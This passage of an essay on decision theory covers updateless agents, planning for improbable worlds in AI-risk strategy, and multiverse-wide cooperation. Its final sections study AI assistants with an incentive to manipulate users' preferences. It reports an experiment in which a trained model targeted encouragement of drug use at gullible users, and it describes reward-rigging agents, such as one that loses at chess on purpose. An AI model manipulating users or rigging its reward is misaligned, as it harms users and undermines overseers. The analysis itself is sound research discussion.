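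The case for paying seems strong for someone choosing a policy in advance or deciding what sort of agent to build. It is much weaker for someone who first thinks about the matter when Omega asks for the money, unless she cares about what happens in worlds she knows aren't real.

Suppose the lamp agent learns for certain that it is in the closed world, and knows that a perfect predictor in the open world would have lit 1,000 lamps there if the agent were going to put out one of its own in the closed world. By the original probabilities, putting out the lamp is worth 1 − 0.999 = 0.001 lamps on average. An updateless agent would therefore put out a real lamp for the sake of a world that it knows isn't real. It would refuse to put out two lamps, because updateless agents have the same break-even point, calculated with the earlier probabilities.

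Sacrifices like this are easier to accept if the agent gets the benefit in the same world. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if you'll pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies 99 per cent of the time. Being left to die would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. If the driver always believes honest people, a policy of paying costs you $1,000, while a policy of promising and then refusing costs you the equivalent of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.

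Once you are in town, you would still be better off keeping the $1,000, but a person who would keep it seldom reaches town. *Decisions are not about changing the world* concludes that deciding is finding out which possible world you live in, like being a passenger in a car. A commenter objects that real drivers steer their cars, but the calculation works on either view.

Predictors don't always reward sacrifices. The same post discusses a predictor who knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. The predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true:

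- You don't have termites, and you will pay.
- You do have termites, and you won't pay.

Paying doesn't get rid of termites, even though everyone who gets the letter and pays turns out to have none. If 1 per cent of houses have termites, a policy of paying costs $990 on average and saves nothing. Refusing is at least as good as paying in both worlds, so there is no conflict between the two worlds.

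### Planning for a hopeful world

People who work on AI risk have had a practical dispute about acting for improbable worlds. In April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post about the *alignment problem*, roughly the problem of making sure that very capable AI systems do what people would want. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the post's main claims as being that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival by aiming at "dying with dignity".

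The *odds* of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and the *log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log odds, so going from 1 : 1,000,000 to 2 : 1,000,000 adds as much as going from 1 : 2 to 1 : 1. The second change raises the probability of survival by more than 160,000 times as much as the first, but someone whose chances are dreadful may find it encouraging to have a scale on which she can make progress.

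Log odds are a poor guide to gambles, though. A plan that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of survival gives an overall chance of 0.55 per cent. That is better than a guaranteed 0.5 per cent chance, but the plan has lower average log odds.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's advice as a remedy for inactivity. When nothing they can do has a decent chance of success, people often do nothing, such as lying in bed all day with depression, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. According to the post, changing their psychology would be ideal but very hard. The post treats inactivity in people who have little influence as a quirk of human psychology and not as good reasoning.

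Yudkowsky also warned against another way of keeping up one's spirits. Someone with a scheme that almost certainly won't work may argue that everyone will die anyway if it fails, so she might as well plan as though it will succeed. The lamp agent reasons the same way when it ignores the closed world, and the reasoning is correct if nothing she does matters when the scheme fails. Yudkowsky thinks this condition is rarely met. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpected went well and people who had kept their beliefs accurate and saved their resources were ready to take advantage of it. Someone who spends everything on her favourite scheme is less likely to be ready.

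For example, suppose the scheme raises the chance of survival by one in 1,000, but the people and money it uses would have raised it by three in 1,000 if used to prepare for surprises. Choosing the scheme then lowers the overall chance of survival by two in 1,000. Its supporter overlooks this because she assumes that all the worlds in which the scheme fails are lost.

Yudkowsky also worries that people keep adding convenient assumptions. Each time they learn something discouraging, they say they would be doomed if it were true and assume it isn't. The table shows what happens if the assumptions are independent and each has a probability of one half. The last column gives the break-even loss in the other worlds for a policy that gains 1,000 units if every assumption is true.

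| Number of assumptions | Probability that all are true | Break-even loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1/32 | about 32 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | about 1 |
| 20 | about one in a million | about 0.001 |

Making many assumptions isn't a mistake if her choice makes no difference unless all ten are true. She can then ignore the other worlds, however probable they are. But the claim that she is "doomed anyway" in those worlds has to be much closer to the truth than it would with a single assumption. With one assumption, the worlds she ignores outweigh the hopeful one only if she has more influence in them. With ten, they are 1,023 times as probable as the hopeful world, so they outweigh it even if her influence in them is only a thousandth as large.

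The set of worlds shrinks more slowly if the assumptions tend to be true together. If alignment is easier than expected in one way, for example, it may be easier in others. But someone who makes such assumptions without keeping track of them can't tell how probable the remaining worlds are.

Ladish largely agrees with Yudkowsky about strategy but finds "dying with dignity" demotivating, and prefers a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly should "play to her outs", which means identifying the cards that could still win her the game and playing as if she will draw one. If two of the forty cards left in her deck would save her, she has a 5 per cent chance of drawing one next. Planning for those two cards may make her lose more heavily when she doesn't draw them, but that doesn't matter, because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one.

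Ladish also answers the charge that this encourages people to assume whatever they find comfortable. He distinguishes unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to all succeed. This seems right if all of them are necessary. If one is useless without the others, the person working on it can ignore the worlds in which the others fail, unless she could do something more useful in those worlds.

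Several commenters on Ladish's post point out that the analogy has limits. A card player can list everything in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One commenter suggests that people who like Ladish's phrase should first imagine someone screaming at them that they will never know all their outs. Suppose a drastic plan has a 1 per cent chance of saving humanity, and there is a 3 per cent chance that something nobody has noticed will save it. If the plan would halve that second chance, it loses 1.5 percentage points to gain one.

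Another commenter worries that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would often work against each other. A third notes that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many careful ones. Ladish agrees that this is a legitimate concern, but says that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He is more worried that too few people are trying to devise good plans, and reports that a leading alignment researcher lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

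Yudkowsky's pessimism gives him a reason not to do harm. He asks why anyone would break their ethical rules for a plan that isn't going to save the world anyway. Under the break-even condition, a lower chance of success justifies less harm. But this restrains only those who care about the people they might hurt, so it wouldn't restrain an agent like the one that floods cellars, however pessimistic it was about its lamps.

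A person also doesn't necessarily have much influence in a hopeful world. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* compares assuming that alignment is hard with assuming that it is easy, by multiplying the probability of each case by how much value people can get in it. If alignment is easy, humanity may be likely to survive whatever any one person does. Suppose the hard case has a probability of 0.9, and someone's work on it would raise the chance of survival there by 0.1 percentage points. The easy case has a probability of 0.1, and her work on it would raise the chance there by 0.5 points. Working on the hard case then adds 0.09 points overall and working on the easy case adds 0.05, so she should work on the hard case.

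With other numbers, she should work on the easy case. For instance, if her work could raise the chance of survival there by two percentage points, it would add 0.2 points overall. The post still opposes acting as if alignment were easy, on the grounds that one should cooperate with one's "counterfactual selves", the people one would have been if things had gone differently. This resembles the updateless argument for paying Omega. Someone who rejects that argument can still compare the two cases by their probabilities and her influence in each.

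## Can agents with influence in different worlds trade?

An agent that can use a resource only in an improbable world may be easy to bargain with, because it loses nothing by giving up its share in every other world. Suppose the lamp agent shares a battery with a bell agent, which values only the ringing of certain bells. The battery holds ten units of charge. The lamp agent can use charge only in the open world, and the bell agent only in the closed one.

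If they split the battery evenly, half the charge goes to waste whichever world is real. They could instead sign a contract that gives the lamp agent all ten units if the world is open and the bell agent all ten if it is closed. The table shows how much usable charge each can expect.

| | Lamp agent | Bell agent |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 | 0.999 × 5 = 4.995 |
| Contract | 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 |

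The contract doubles both agents' expected gains. It would do so even if they disagreed about how probable the open world is, because each agent uses the same probability to calculate its gain with and without the contract. The lamp agent will almost certainly end up with nothing, but the five units it gives up in the closed world were worthless to it.

The neighbours whose cellars the lamp agent would flood might be able to make a similar deal. If they had a way to light lamps in the open world, they could promise to light 1,001 there in return for the agent not pressing the button. That promise is worth 1.001 expected lamps to the agent, slightly more than pressing, and 999 times out of 1,000 the neighbours would not have to light any.

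### What the contract needs

Both agents have to find out which world is real before they use the charge. If they can't, a contract can only set a fixed split, with x units for the lamp agent and 10 − x for the bell agent in either world. One agent then gains only what the other loses, so no contract is better for both than the even split.

The evidence needn't be perfect, though. If a test gives the right answer with probability a in either world, the contract gives each agent an average of 10a units in the world where it can use them. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time gives them six units each, and a coin toss gives them five, the same as the even split.

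The loser also has to honour the contract. That is easy when the charge is useless to it, but the loser usually wants to keep its share. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives an example with two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and Bob likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each will get two buttons connected to a machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which. One button sends cake to the person who presses it, and the other sends 20 per cent more cake to the other person. Each can press only one button.

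Suppose the flavours are equally likely, the smaller amount is one cake, and Ann values a vanilla cake at 1 and a strawberry cake at 2. Her results are below, and Bob's averages are the same.

| Agreement | Strawberry | Vanilla | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to themselves | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send it to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

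The last agreement is the best for both of them today. But if the machine makes vanilla, Ann gets nothing, even though she could have a cake by pressing the other button. If Bob expects her to do that, he has little reason to send her his strawberry cake. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit before they learn the flavour. An updateless agent would keep to the agreement anyway, and so would people who expected a court to enforce it.

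Finally, the trade works only if neither side expects to do better by force. Suppose the bell agent would win a fight over the battery nine times out of ten, and the fight would use up one unit of charge. Fighting would give it an average of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units in the closed world, so it wouldn't settle for five. The contract gives it ten there, so it has no reason to fight.

If the bells also worked in the open world, and the two worlds were equally likely, the same contract would give the bell agent an average of only five usable units, so it would prefer to fight. The lamp agent could prevent this by also offering it seven of the ten units in the open world, which would raise the bell agent's average to 8.5. The lamp agent would keep three units where it can use them, compared with an average of 0.9 if they fought.

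### Partners who can't be reached

Ann and Bob could meet and sign an agreement. Oesterheld argues that agents can also gain from cooperating with partners they can never contact, such as civilisations too far away to exchange signals with us. If those civilisations exist, they are part of the same world as us. He uses "multiverse" for any universe, or collection of universes, large enough to contain many such agents.

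This is *multiverse-wide cooperation*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, now calls *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. CLR's *Overview* lists work on the idea up to 2025 but says it isn't currently one of the group's research priorities.

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people get the same letter. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the player herself $5. They can't communicate, and each cares only about her own money. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But everyone gets $38 (19 × $2) if they all cooperate, and only $5 if they all defect.

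If the players are exact copies of one another in identical rooms, they will all make the same choice. Each will get $5 if they all defect or $38 if they all cooperate, so cooperating looks much more sensible. Hofstadter calls this way of thinking *superrationality*. But people who merely seem alike may choose differently. When Hofstadter tried a similar game on his friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated, one of whom had tossed a coin.

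The argument for extending this to distant civilisations goes roughly as follows:

1. The universe probably contains a great many agents who think about such problems much as you do.
2. Some of them want different things from you, because people who reason alike about decisions can still disagree about what matters.
3. Some of them care about what happens in your region, and you care about what happens in theirs.
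4. You can sometimes do a lot for their values at little cost to your own.
5. If you do so, that is evidence that agents who reason like you are doing the same, and some of them will be helping your values.

For example, suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is hardly any left where you live. You can either remove a little more, worth 1 unit to you, or build a society full of art and science, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value them. A distant art lover has all the art she could want and is surrounded by suffering she could easily relieve. You would both do better if each of you worked on what the other wants.

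CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* therefore advises people to consider everything the cooperators value and work on whatever they have a comparative advantage in providing, even if they themselves care most about something else.

If nobody has such an advantage, there may be nothing to gain. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel in a separate universe. If both are equally good at making either, every ton the queen uses for staples is a ton less for paperclips, and cooperation achieves nothing. But if the queen's factories were twice as good at making staples, and the king's were twice as good at making paperclips, both rulers could get twice as much of what they want by making what the other wants.

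The agents you help don't have to be the ones who help you. In another of Oesterheld's games, each person on a long list can either keep $2 or give the next person $5. Nobody can repay the person above her. But if they all reason alike and don't know their positions, each should give, because the person above her will probably make the same choice.

The reasoning can fail if they do know their positions. The person at the top has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2. The second person can predict this and keeps hers too, and so on down the list.

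### How a negligible influence adds up

In most of the earlier calculations, an agent's choice didn't affect how probable each world was. Here it does, because a world full of cooperators is more probable if you cooperate. *Evidential decision theory* takes this into account by using the probability of each world given the act:

EU(a) = Σ p(w | a) × U(a, w)

Suppose there is only one other agent. Each of you can take c units for yourself or give the other b units. By this theory, you should give if

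b > c / [P(C | C) − P(C | D)]

where P(C | C) is the probability that the other agent gives if you do, and P(C | D) is the probability that it gives if you don't. If the two of you are 80 per cent likely to make the same choice, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so b has to be more than 5/3 of c. If your choice changes the other agent's probability of giving by only one percentage point, b has to be more than 100 times c.

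Few distant agents are likely to resemble you closely, which looks like a strong objection to the whole idea. Oesterheld replies that there may be enormous numbers of distant agents. If your cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect ten million more cooperators, even if a far larger number of agents are no more likely to cooperate.

Suppose the billion agents are divided evenly among 1,000 sets of values, and each can produce either 1 unit for its own values or 1.2 units for someone else's. Of the ten million extra cooperators, about 10,000 will help your values, which adds 12,000 units. About 10,000 others share your values and stop working on them, which removes 10,000 units, and you give up one unit too. Your values gain about 2,000 units overall, although you could have added only one by working on them yourself.

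The weak correlation hardly matters here because it reduces the losses as well as the gains. If you cooperate, agents with other values are only slightly more likely to help you, but agents who share your values are also only slightly more likely to give up their own projects. With enough agents, your own sacrifice becomes negligible, and cooperating is worthwhile whenever b is even a little larger than c.

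The calculation assumes that you care about the total across all regions. Someone who only wants a certain theorem to be proved somewhere gains nothing from a second proof. An average utilitarian like Ava may have more reason to plan for a small universe. If there are infinitely many agents, the totals may be infinite too. CLR treats this as a problem for nearly everyone who adds up value, and hopes that somebody will solve it.

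Oesterheld argues that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number is usually not Pascal's mugging, though it may sound like it. In Oesterheld's analogy, a box holds a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, so it almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. Similarly, you can be fairly confident that some distant agents will cooperate because agents like you do.

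This depends on the chances being mostly independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all billion agents choose as you do, and a 99 per cent chance that none of their choices are correlated with yours, the expected number of extra cooperators is still ten million, but you will probably get none. Doubts about the theory itself are all-or-nothing in this way, because if correlated choices don't count, they don't count for any of the billion agents.

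### Which values gain?

The lamp agent gains nothing from this kind of cooperation, because it cares only about one sealed planet, where distant agents can't light lamps. Oesterheld gives the example of the Namuhs, who care only about members of their own species and could not exist under our laws of physics. We can't help them, however well they reason about cooperation. An agent that valued lamps anywhere would be a much better partner.

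CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* predicts that the values others can help will benefit unequally. Common values should get more weight than rare ones. Simple values, such as forms of utilitarianism, have an advantage because agents in many places will have thought of them, while few will think of a local custom elsewhere. Values that are easy to satisfy will also do well if people choose projects carelessly, because the obvious projects tend to serve them.

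Agents whose values are hard to satisfy could easily lose out by cooperating. Suppose cooperators score every set of values from 0 to 1 and try to maximise the sum. An agent that wants something almost never attainable then has almost no effect on their decisions, because the score for its values is nearly always 0 whatever they do. It would give up its own projects for little in return, so it has no reason to join.

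One remedy is *variance normalisation*, which rescales the scores so that they all vary equally. Suppose half the outcomes that cooperators could bring about satisfy Ann's values, and one in a thousand satisfies the lamp lover's. The standard deviations of their scores are then 0.5 and about 0.032, so we multiply the lamp lover's scores by about 16 to make them equal. Cooperators would still spend most of their time on other things, but they would take a rare chance to light the lamps even if it meant passing up a dozen chances to please Ann.

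People may be tempted to choose whichever rule favours their own values. CLR calls one version of this mistake "superrationalizing". Someone with popular values might decide that a quick, rough effort is good enough, since rough efforts tend to help popular causes. But someone with unusual values has no such reason to be careless, so she won't follow the same rule. Oesterheld makes a similar point about a player called Dennis, who decides that everyone should cooperate except people named Dennis. His reasons might lead Dana to make an exception for herself, but not for him.

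CLR also worries that agents may differ too much in their resources, their knowledge and the age of their civilisations for their choices to be linked at all. The post's answer is that they may still face the same general problem of choosing a rule that works well for everyone. A rich agent and a poor one can both follow the rule "help where you can do the most good for the least cost" while doing quite different things. This is reasonable, but a general rule is easy to misapply, and CLR admits that it may be too complicated for humans to get right.

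### Guessing what strangers want

We have had no contact with these distant agents, so it isn't obvious how to help them. CLR suggests starting with the values we can study on Earth, assuming that a good part of the universe resembles our surroundings. Much of its advice is therefore to cooperate more with other people.

Oesterheld adds that our guess about other agents' values needn't be exact. If values vary continuously across the universe, a slightly wrong guess will help agents whose values differ slightly from the ones we had in mind. But if values form small clusters with wide gaps between them, a slightly wrong guess may help nobody. He thinks some agents probably do have values in those gaps, because a large enough universe would contain many variations on every culture.

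This seems enough to support cautious rules, such as not damaging something that others value greatly for a small gain. It is weaker support for giving strangers' values as much weight as one's own. In the example with a billion agents, helping others produced 1.2 units instead of one. If a quarter of that help missed its target, it would produce only 0.9 units, and everyone would do better by looking after their own values.

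### What if only causes count?

Under *causal decision theory*, the link between distant choices doesn't matter, because you should consider only what your act would cause. Your act can't affect a place that no signal can reach. The distant agents will do the same thing whether or not you help them, so if you help them, you give something up and get nothing in return. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent sided with causal decision theory in its best-known test case, and about 20 per cent took the opposite view.

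Its defenders can point to cases in which following correlations looks foolish. Suppose people who chew gum die of throat abscesses more often than people who don't, but only because a gene causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die and 99 per cent of non-chewers do. Without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing lowers the risk in both groups, so you should obviously chew, even though chewers are more likely to have the gene.

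Oesterheld replies that the gum case involves a different kind of correlation. A gene influences people's choices from outside, whereas two agents who use the same reasoning reach the same answer, just as two calculators do. He also doubts that evidential decision theory implies that you shouldn't chew gum. If the gene works by making people want gum, someone who decides after reading the study learns little about her genes from her decision.

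The reply is convincing for exact copies but harder to apply to strangers who merely reason similarly, because nobody has a precise account of how much such agents' choices depend on each other. An experiment wouldn't settle the dispute. If you cooperated with your copy and you both won money, a causal decision theorist would say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so you could have won more by defecting.

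Even a causal decision theorist would sometimes commit to cooperating. If she learns that someone will copy her tonight and make her play Hofstadter's game against the copies tomorrow, she should make a firm commitment today, because the copies will inherit it. This gives her no reason to help distant civilisations, since nothing she does now can affect how they came to reason as they do. If the universe keeps splitting into branches, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, it might give her a reason to cooperate with future versions of herself. But those versions would presumably want much the same things as she does, which leaves less to trade.

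## What changes if the values themselves can be altered?

The lamp agent's utility function has stayed fixed so far. An agent may instead serve somebody else's values, like an AI assistant that scores points for giving a person what they want. If the person's wants can change, the assistant can score more either by getting better at providing what the person wants or by getting the person to want something easier to provide.

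Suppose an assistant scores 10 for serving someone who wants A and 1 for serving someone who wants B. Its user wants B. The assistant can try to persuade him to want A, which costs it 0.5 and works with probability q. If it fails, it serves B as before. The expected scores are:

- Serving B at once: 1
- Trying to persuade him first: 10q + (1 − q) − 0.5 = 0.5 + 9q

Trying is better when 9q is more than 0.5, so when q is above about 5.6 per cent.

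We can treat q as the probability of the worlds in which someone could change this user's mind. If q is 10 per cent, the assistant gains 0.4 points on average by trying, although it wastes its effort nine times out of ten. Its influence over what the user wants is zero in most worlds and large in a few, like the voter's influence over the election.

Both original worries return in a new form. If q is below 5.6 per cent, the assistant doesn't try to change the user's wants, but it still serves B, so it isn't inactive. If q is above 5.6 per cent, it does try, and the attempt is a pure loss in the worlds where the user's wants don't change, and probably a nuisance to him as well. In the lamp agent's case, the neighbours' cellars flooded only when the button failed, but here the more serious harm may come in the worlds where the attempt succeeds, because the assistant then overrides what the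 user wanted.

The lamp agent did less damage to its own lamps when it had a test for which world it was in, but such a test can make things worse for the assistant's users. Suppose only 2 per cent of them are open to persuasion. Without a test, the assistant would lose 0.5 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.32 points per user by trying to persuade everybody, so it leaves them all alone. If it can tell who is persuadable, it tries to persuade only those users and gains 0.02 × 8.5 = 0.17 points per user.

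Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this sort of targeting in an experiment. They trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, some of whom told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs. Certain users approved if the chatbot encouraged them. Even when these were only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. It exploited what these users already wanted rather than changing it, but the targeting works in the same way. The users' background details hinted at who was gullible, which may have made gullible users easier to spot than real ones would be.

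### Scores that only look equivalent

If the user will always want B, the assistant's choice doesn't depend on how the designer scores B relative to A. Adding 9 points to every outcome in which the user wants B raises the score of every option equally, so the assistant does the same thing as before.

If a person who wants A might change his mind, the extra points matter. With them, serving B scores 10, so persuading him to want B gains nothing and loses 0.5 points. If the designer adds 30 points instead, serving B scores 31, and the assistant has a reason to persuade people who want A to want B.

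*Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI whose task is to satisfy human preferences. Many ways of scoring that task are equivalent if the AI can't influence the preferences, but very different if it can. The post suggests using this difference to test whether a learning process is honest. If it is, the values a person ends up with shouldn't depend sensitively on such details of the scoring.

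The test works if the AI's only option is to turn the person into what the post calls an "engineered fanatic" with some particular set of values. But the AI might instead turn them into someone who agrees to whatever it suggests. It would want to do that under many different scorings, so the test would not detect it.

A designer could also try to remove the incentive by making the scores for A and B equal. That works only while she knows how well the assistant can serve each. If the assistant later finds a way of providing A that scores 15, it has a reason to persuade people again.

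### Learning what to value, or choosing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while acting on what they have learned so far. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. A child who learns to value banking gets a reward of 10, and one who learns to value medicine gets 1, because success in banking comes more easily.

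A *reward function* here is a utility function over complete histories of what the agent does and observes. A *learning process* gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the history h is complete. The average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities, is the reward function the agent can expect to end up with.

A learning process is *riggable* if that average depends on the agent's policy. For an *uninfluenceable* process, whose outcome depends only on outside facts,

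P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ runs over the possible environments. The history affects how probable each environment is, but the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is.

The child's learning process can be of either kind, or in between, depending on what the parents might say.

| What the child believes | Kind of process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
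| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Influenceable but not riggable | Each parent offers even odds, but they may disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent |

Armstrong and colleagues show that the middle case isn't always harmless. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent flips the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

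A riggable process can lead to stranger choices. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever career it ends up with. Asking the mother yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking her is worth 9 instead of 10 under the banking reward function, and 0 instead of 1 under the medical one. The child chooses the action that is worse under both reward functions because it leads to the one that gives higher rewards.

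Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a guaranteed sacrifice of this kind. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one. They also prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same best behaviour.

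### An agent that can't choose its values still acts

One fix is to base the agent's values on what would have happened without its interference. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes down in an hour's time can write its own. If people instead tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it learns nothing about that reward by writing its own.

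Armstrong and colleagues compared a repaired agent with an ordinary one on a small grid. The agent starts between some money, which gives a banker 10 points, and a stethoscope, which gives a doctor 1 point. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The agent loses 0.1 points with every move. The ordinary agent gives each career a probability of one half until it asks a parent. The repaired agent treats whichever career the mother would name as the right one. The table shows what each agent learned to do and its average score if the mother is right.

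| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
| They agree, answer unknown | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

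In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it could have predicted, because it can't count itself as a banker until someone tells it that it is one. In the second row, it avoids asking. Without asking, it still gives banking a probability of one half, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

The repaired agent cannot influence what it ought to value, but it always acts. It fetches whatever the mother would recommend, and if it doesn't know what that is, it finds out. In the last row, taking the money without asking would score 4.9 on average, so asking raises the average by 0.3 points.

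The same goes for the assistant with the persuadable user. If its score depends on what he wanted at the start, persuading him costs 0.5 and gains nothing, so it gets on with serving B. (If persuasion were free, it would be indifferent to trying it, and something else would have to break the tie.)

The grid is a very simple world, and the repair is hard to apply in a complicated one. Armstrong and colleagues point out that somebody would have to define "asking" and "parent" rigorously in advance, and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

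The agent also needs some fact to learn. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one person argues that our values are already implicit in the way our brains work. Another accepts something like this for narrow values, such as having a nice time, but thinks that people form views about how the universe should be in the long run only at the end of a process of reflection. The first commenter asks why anyone should care about the result of that process unless they already value it. If the second commenter is right, an assistant that helps people reflect can't simply discover their long-run values, because its help may affect which values they form.

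### Which version of a person should an assistant serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which a person's values can change, called a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. Each step has a state of the world and a *cognitive state*, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can alter both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good by the person's present values and bad by their later ones.

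In this model, an assistant *influences* the person if the probabilities of the person's future cognitive states differ from what they would have been had the assistant done nothing throughout.

For example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate each further showing at +100. The assistant should never show them to him according to his current values, but always show them according to the values he would have as a believer. No policy is best by both sets of values, and the model doesn't determine which set is right.

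Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the assistant.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards influence even more freely |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early wants, and can still reward influence |
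| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the assistant | Can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Permits influence that works quickly |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | Someone has to pick it, and it can still reward influence |
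| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often leaves only inaction |

On real-time reward, the assistant loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one, so it benefits from turning Bob into a believer if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two reward functions. A planner that looks far enough ahead will alter a person if the altered person would give higher rewards on average than the unaltered one ever could.

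The persuasion example works the same way. If the assistant will serve its user 100 times instead of once, persuading him gains 900 points if it works, and trying still loses only 0.5. The assistant should then try whenever q is above about 0.06 per cent, or one chance in 1,800.

Making the assistant short-sighted doesn't solve the problem, because some influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the reader trust the recommendations less afterwards, and a planner that ignores the future doesn't account for that loss of trust.

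The initial-reward objective has a less obvious flaw. It can give an assistant a reason to change a person, even though it ignores any change in what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing it and would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial wants pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he gets. The assistant can't change what Derek wanted at the start, so its learning process is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Such a process prevents an agent from rigging its own values, but it doesn't always protect the person.

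### A veto for every possible self

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. If several policies pass, the assistant must choose one that no other policy beats under some of those reward functions without doing worse under others.

Suppose Bob's printer is broken, and he would be glad to have it fixed whether or not he came to believe in conspiracy theories. The assistant is allowed to fix it, but not to show him conspiracy theories, because his present self objects to that. Now suppose the assistant could also turn Bob into someone who hates printers and would rather it left this one broken. This Bob may never exist, but he is a person Bob could become, so he also has a veto, and the assistant is no longer allowed to fix the printer.

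Each new self that an assistant could bring about can only shorten the list of things it may do, so the more easily it can alter someone's values, the more likely it is to end up doing nothing. An assistant following ParetoUD may therefore do nothing because it has too much influence, which is close to the opposite of the original worry that an agent would do nothing because it had too little. This inactivity comes from the rule itself rather than from how the assistant breaks ties, because ParetoUD compares every policy with doing nothing, and doing nothing always passes.

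Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too restrictive, and suggest that if no policy except inaction passes, people might reconsider whether to build the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They think that influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, and they would rather set limits on it. Two of the limits they propose are these:

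- **Inner coherence.** People have urges, goals, commitments and values that can pull in different directions. The assistant may not let the conflict between them, added up over time, exceed some tolerance.
- **Reflective endorsement.** When the person looks back at the end, their dissatisfaction with how things went may not exceed some tolerance either.

These limits leave the assistant much more freedom than giving every possible self a veto would. But a yes-man would meet both limits perfectly, since he feels no conflict and regrets nothing, so ruling out that outcome would depend mostly on the protection against manipulation that Kanwal and Tran also want. They present their proposal as a sketch, and someone would still have to choose the tolerances and find a way to measure states of mind that nobody can observe directly.

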